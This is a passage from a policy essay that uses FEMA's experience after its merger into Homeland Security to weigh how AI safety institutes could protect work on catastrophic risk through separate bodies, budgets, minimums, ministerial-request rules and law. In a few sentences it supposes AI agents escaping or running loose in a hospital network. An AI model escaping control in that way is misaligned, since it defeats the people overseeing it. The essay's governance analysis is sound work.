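| 2005 | $960 million | $2,385 million | 29% |

All-hazards grants rose by more than three-quarters while their share of the total halved, so the share alone is a misleading measure, as it is for an institute's staff. But most of the 2005 money outside the terrorism programmes went to fire services, and only 5% of all the grant money went to the main programme for general emergency management. The terrorism grants came with strict conditions, and state officials felt that meeting them took effort away from natural hazards. Terrorism therefore seems to have displaced other work more through rules and officials' attention than through cuts to grants.

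Whether the merger caused FEMA's failure is also disputed. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2006), in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, found "no evidence" that placing FEMA in the department was itself a problem. The committee blamed inexperienced leaders and shortages of money and staff. FEMA had failed in much the same way after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, then improved under a new director, James Lee Witt, while still independent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*, the committee's chair called FEMA "in shambles and beyond repair", yet the committee wanted its replacement to stay in the department.

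Auditors took a similar view. GAO's *Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2006), testimony from Congress's audit office, suggested that a clear mission, trained leaders and adequate resources may matter more to an agency than its place in government. The DHS Office of Inspector General also found problems that predated the merger, including long-standing vacancies. FEMA had gone through more than five reorganisations in a decade.

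The senators did criticise the department for taking responsibility for preparedness away from FEMA after the merger, which left FEMA with much less contact with state officials before a disaster. The House select committee reports that Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, and his aides thought preparedness needed a law-enforcement element in an age of terrorism. Ridge could make this change because FEMA was now part of the department. The merger made it easier for leaders with other priorities to take work away from FEMA, though it did not make the agency's failure inevitable.

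Nobody can say exactly how much money FEMA lost to the Department of Homeland Security. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, put the amount diverted at $77.9 million over three years, while the department's finance chief conceded $25 million. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2007) found that programmes worth over $1.3 billion had moved into FEMA and nearly $1.5 billion had moved out. FEMA lacked the records to show how these transfers affected its day-to-day work. AI institutes will have the same problem in ten years unless they start recording now how much staff time goes to each type of risk.

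The comparison with AI institutes fails in several ways. One is that the displacement ran in the opposite direction from the one many people fear in AI. Because terrorists had recently attacked, a rare threat drew attention away from the storms that regularly hit the Gulf Coast. This suggests that an agency shifts its focus to whatever last shocked the country, which for an AI institute could be either a chatbot scandal or an escaped agent. But Katrina was itself a rare catastrophe, and planning for catastrophes was also neglected. FEMA had asked for $100 million for it in fiscal year 2004, and the department refused.

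FEMA's two jobs also had far more in common than an AI institute's. Auditors cited by the House committee found that 30 of the 36 essential capabilities for emergency workers applied to both terrorism and other disasters, since an evacuation is much the same after a flood or a bomb. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon has little in common with studying lonely teenagers, so if one job displaced the other at an AI institute, it could do more damage.

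FEMA was also much larger, with about 2,500 permanent posts, so losing a few people hurt it far less than it would hurt a small AI institute. If an AI institute failed to run a test, that failure would also be harder to see than people stranded on rooftops, whom television crews can film.

### Designs that protect long-term work

#### Separate bodies

A government can assign catastrophic risk and everyday harms to separate organisations. Each then has its own director to defend its budget, and a chatbot scandal cannot easily move staff out of the biology team. After Hurricane Katrina, the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* made a similar case for separating preparedness from disaster response. It argued that when one agency does both, all the resources go to response and "preparedness never gets done". The Senate committee disagreed, saying that FEMA should handle both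 and that separate agencies for terrorism and natural disasters would duplicate each other's work and confuse local officials.

Duplication would be the main drawback of a split in AI too. Two bodies would need two sets of secure computers and two agreements with each developer, and they would compete for the same engineers. Suppose an institute with a budget of £66 million a year spends £12 million of it on management, security and computing. If a second body needed another £12 million from the same budget, the money left for research would fall from £54 million to £42 million. Australia's institute could hardly afford a split. Each body might also neglect shared weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, because it assumed the other was working on them.

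#### Separate budgets inside one body

A cheaper option is to keep one institute but give it separate budgets for frontier risks and everyday harms, and require the finance ministry's approval to move money between them. Staff can then share software and access to models, and outsiders can see how much each area receives.

Such a division can blur, as it did at FEMA, which had a disaster fund separate from its regular budget. GAO found that some staff paid from the disaster fund did much the same jobs as permanent employees, and that FEMA could send any of its permanent employees to a disaster. It had set no minimum number who had to stay behind. An AI institute could likewise keep separate budgets while its engineers spent the summer on a minister's inquiry. To prevent this, staff would have to record their hours, and managers would have to decide which budget pays for a jailbreak test that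 serves both sides.

#### A fixed minimum for catastrophic risk

Parliament or a minister could require the UK institute to spend a minimum percentage of its budget, or a minimum sum, on catastrophic risk. The table shows how each would work if the institute's £66 million budget changed.

| Total budget | Minimum of 60% | Left for other work | Minimum of £40 million | Left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
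| £66 million | £39.6 million | £26.4 million | £40 million | £26 million |
| £45 million | £27 million | £18 million | £40 million | £5 million |
| £100 million | £60 million | £40 million | £40 million | £60 million |

At the current budget, the percentage and the fixed sum protect almost the same amount for frontier work. If the budget were cut to £45 million, the percentage would let that protected amount fall by almost a third, while the fixed sum would leave very little for other work. If the budget grew, the fixed sum would allow all the new money to go to other work.

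Under either rule, an institute might have to commission another weapons test when a new kind of fraud by AI agents needed attention. The strict terrorism grants had the same drawback, because they paid for equipment against weapons of mass destruction when New Orleans wanted boats. Managers could also meet the minimum on paper by relabelling projects, especially in cybersecurity.

A minimum number of staff for particular tasks would be harder to evade. The institute might have to keep at least six people who can run biology tests, for example. But managers would have to keep those posts even if biology became less urgent, and they might struggle to fill them at government salaries.

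#### A written rule for ministerial requests

A government could also leave the remit unchanged and set rules for how ministers change the institute's work. The minister would put each request in writing. The director would reply with an estimate of the staff time needed and name any project that would have to wait. For a large task, the minister would have to either find extra money or publicly accept the delay. The task would end on a fixed date unless the minister renewed it.

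With such a rule, Canada's minister could still have asked for the review of OpenAI's protocols, but the public might know how many people worked on it, what other work they put aside and whether it is over.

The rule would cause delays. An emergency, such as an AI agent loose in a hospital network, shouldn't have to wait for an estimate, so the rule would need an exception, which ministers might overuse. Publishing a request about a weapon could also tell an enemy what the government fears. A director who keeps sending the minister estimates may get a smaller budget the following year. The rule would do nothing about drift that starts when researchers choose new subjects themselves. But it would cost little, so it would suit small institutes such as Canada's and Australia's. A larger institute could combine it with minimum staffing for its scarcest skills.

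#### Putting the protection into law

A minister who can cancel any of these arrangements by letter may do so after the next scandal. Congress tried to prevent this at FEMA in 2006. Under the U.S. Code's *Preserving the Federal Emergency Management Agency*, the homeland security secretary may not "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's functions, or its ability to perform them, unless Congress passes a new law. The same section allows other parts of the department to borrow FEMA's staff only if this doesn't weaken FEMA's ability to do its own work. An AI institute could apply that test to ministerial requests.

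The Trump administration nevertheless planned to cut FEMA's workforce by half. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the plan violated the protections Congress had given the agency (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, continued to defend a smaller workforce and said that investment in technology could help the agency manage with fewer people (Heckman, 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*). Legal protection gave opponents a way to challenge the cut but did not change the secretary's position.

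Such a law also makes it harder to change course for good reasons. If Parliament had protected all the UK institute's functions in 2023, Kyle could not have dropped bias from its remit with a letter. But the institute might have found it harder to move staff from older subjects to AI agents when the agents began to escape.
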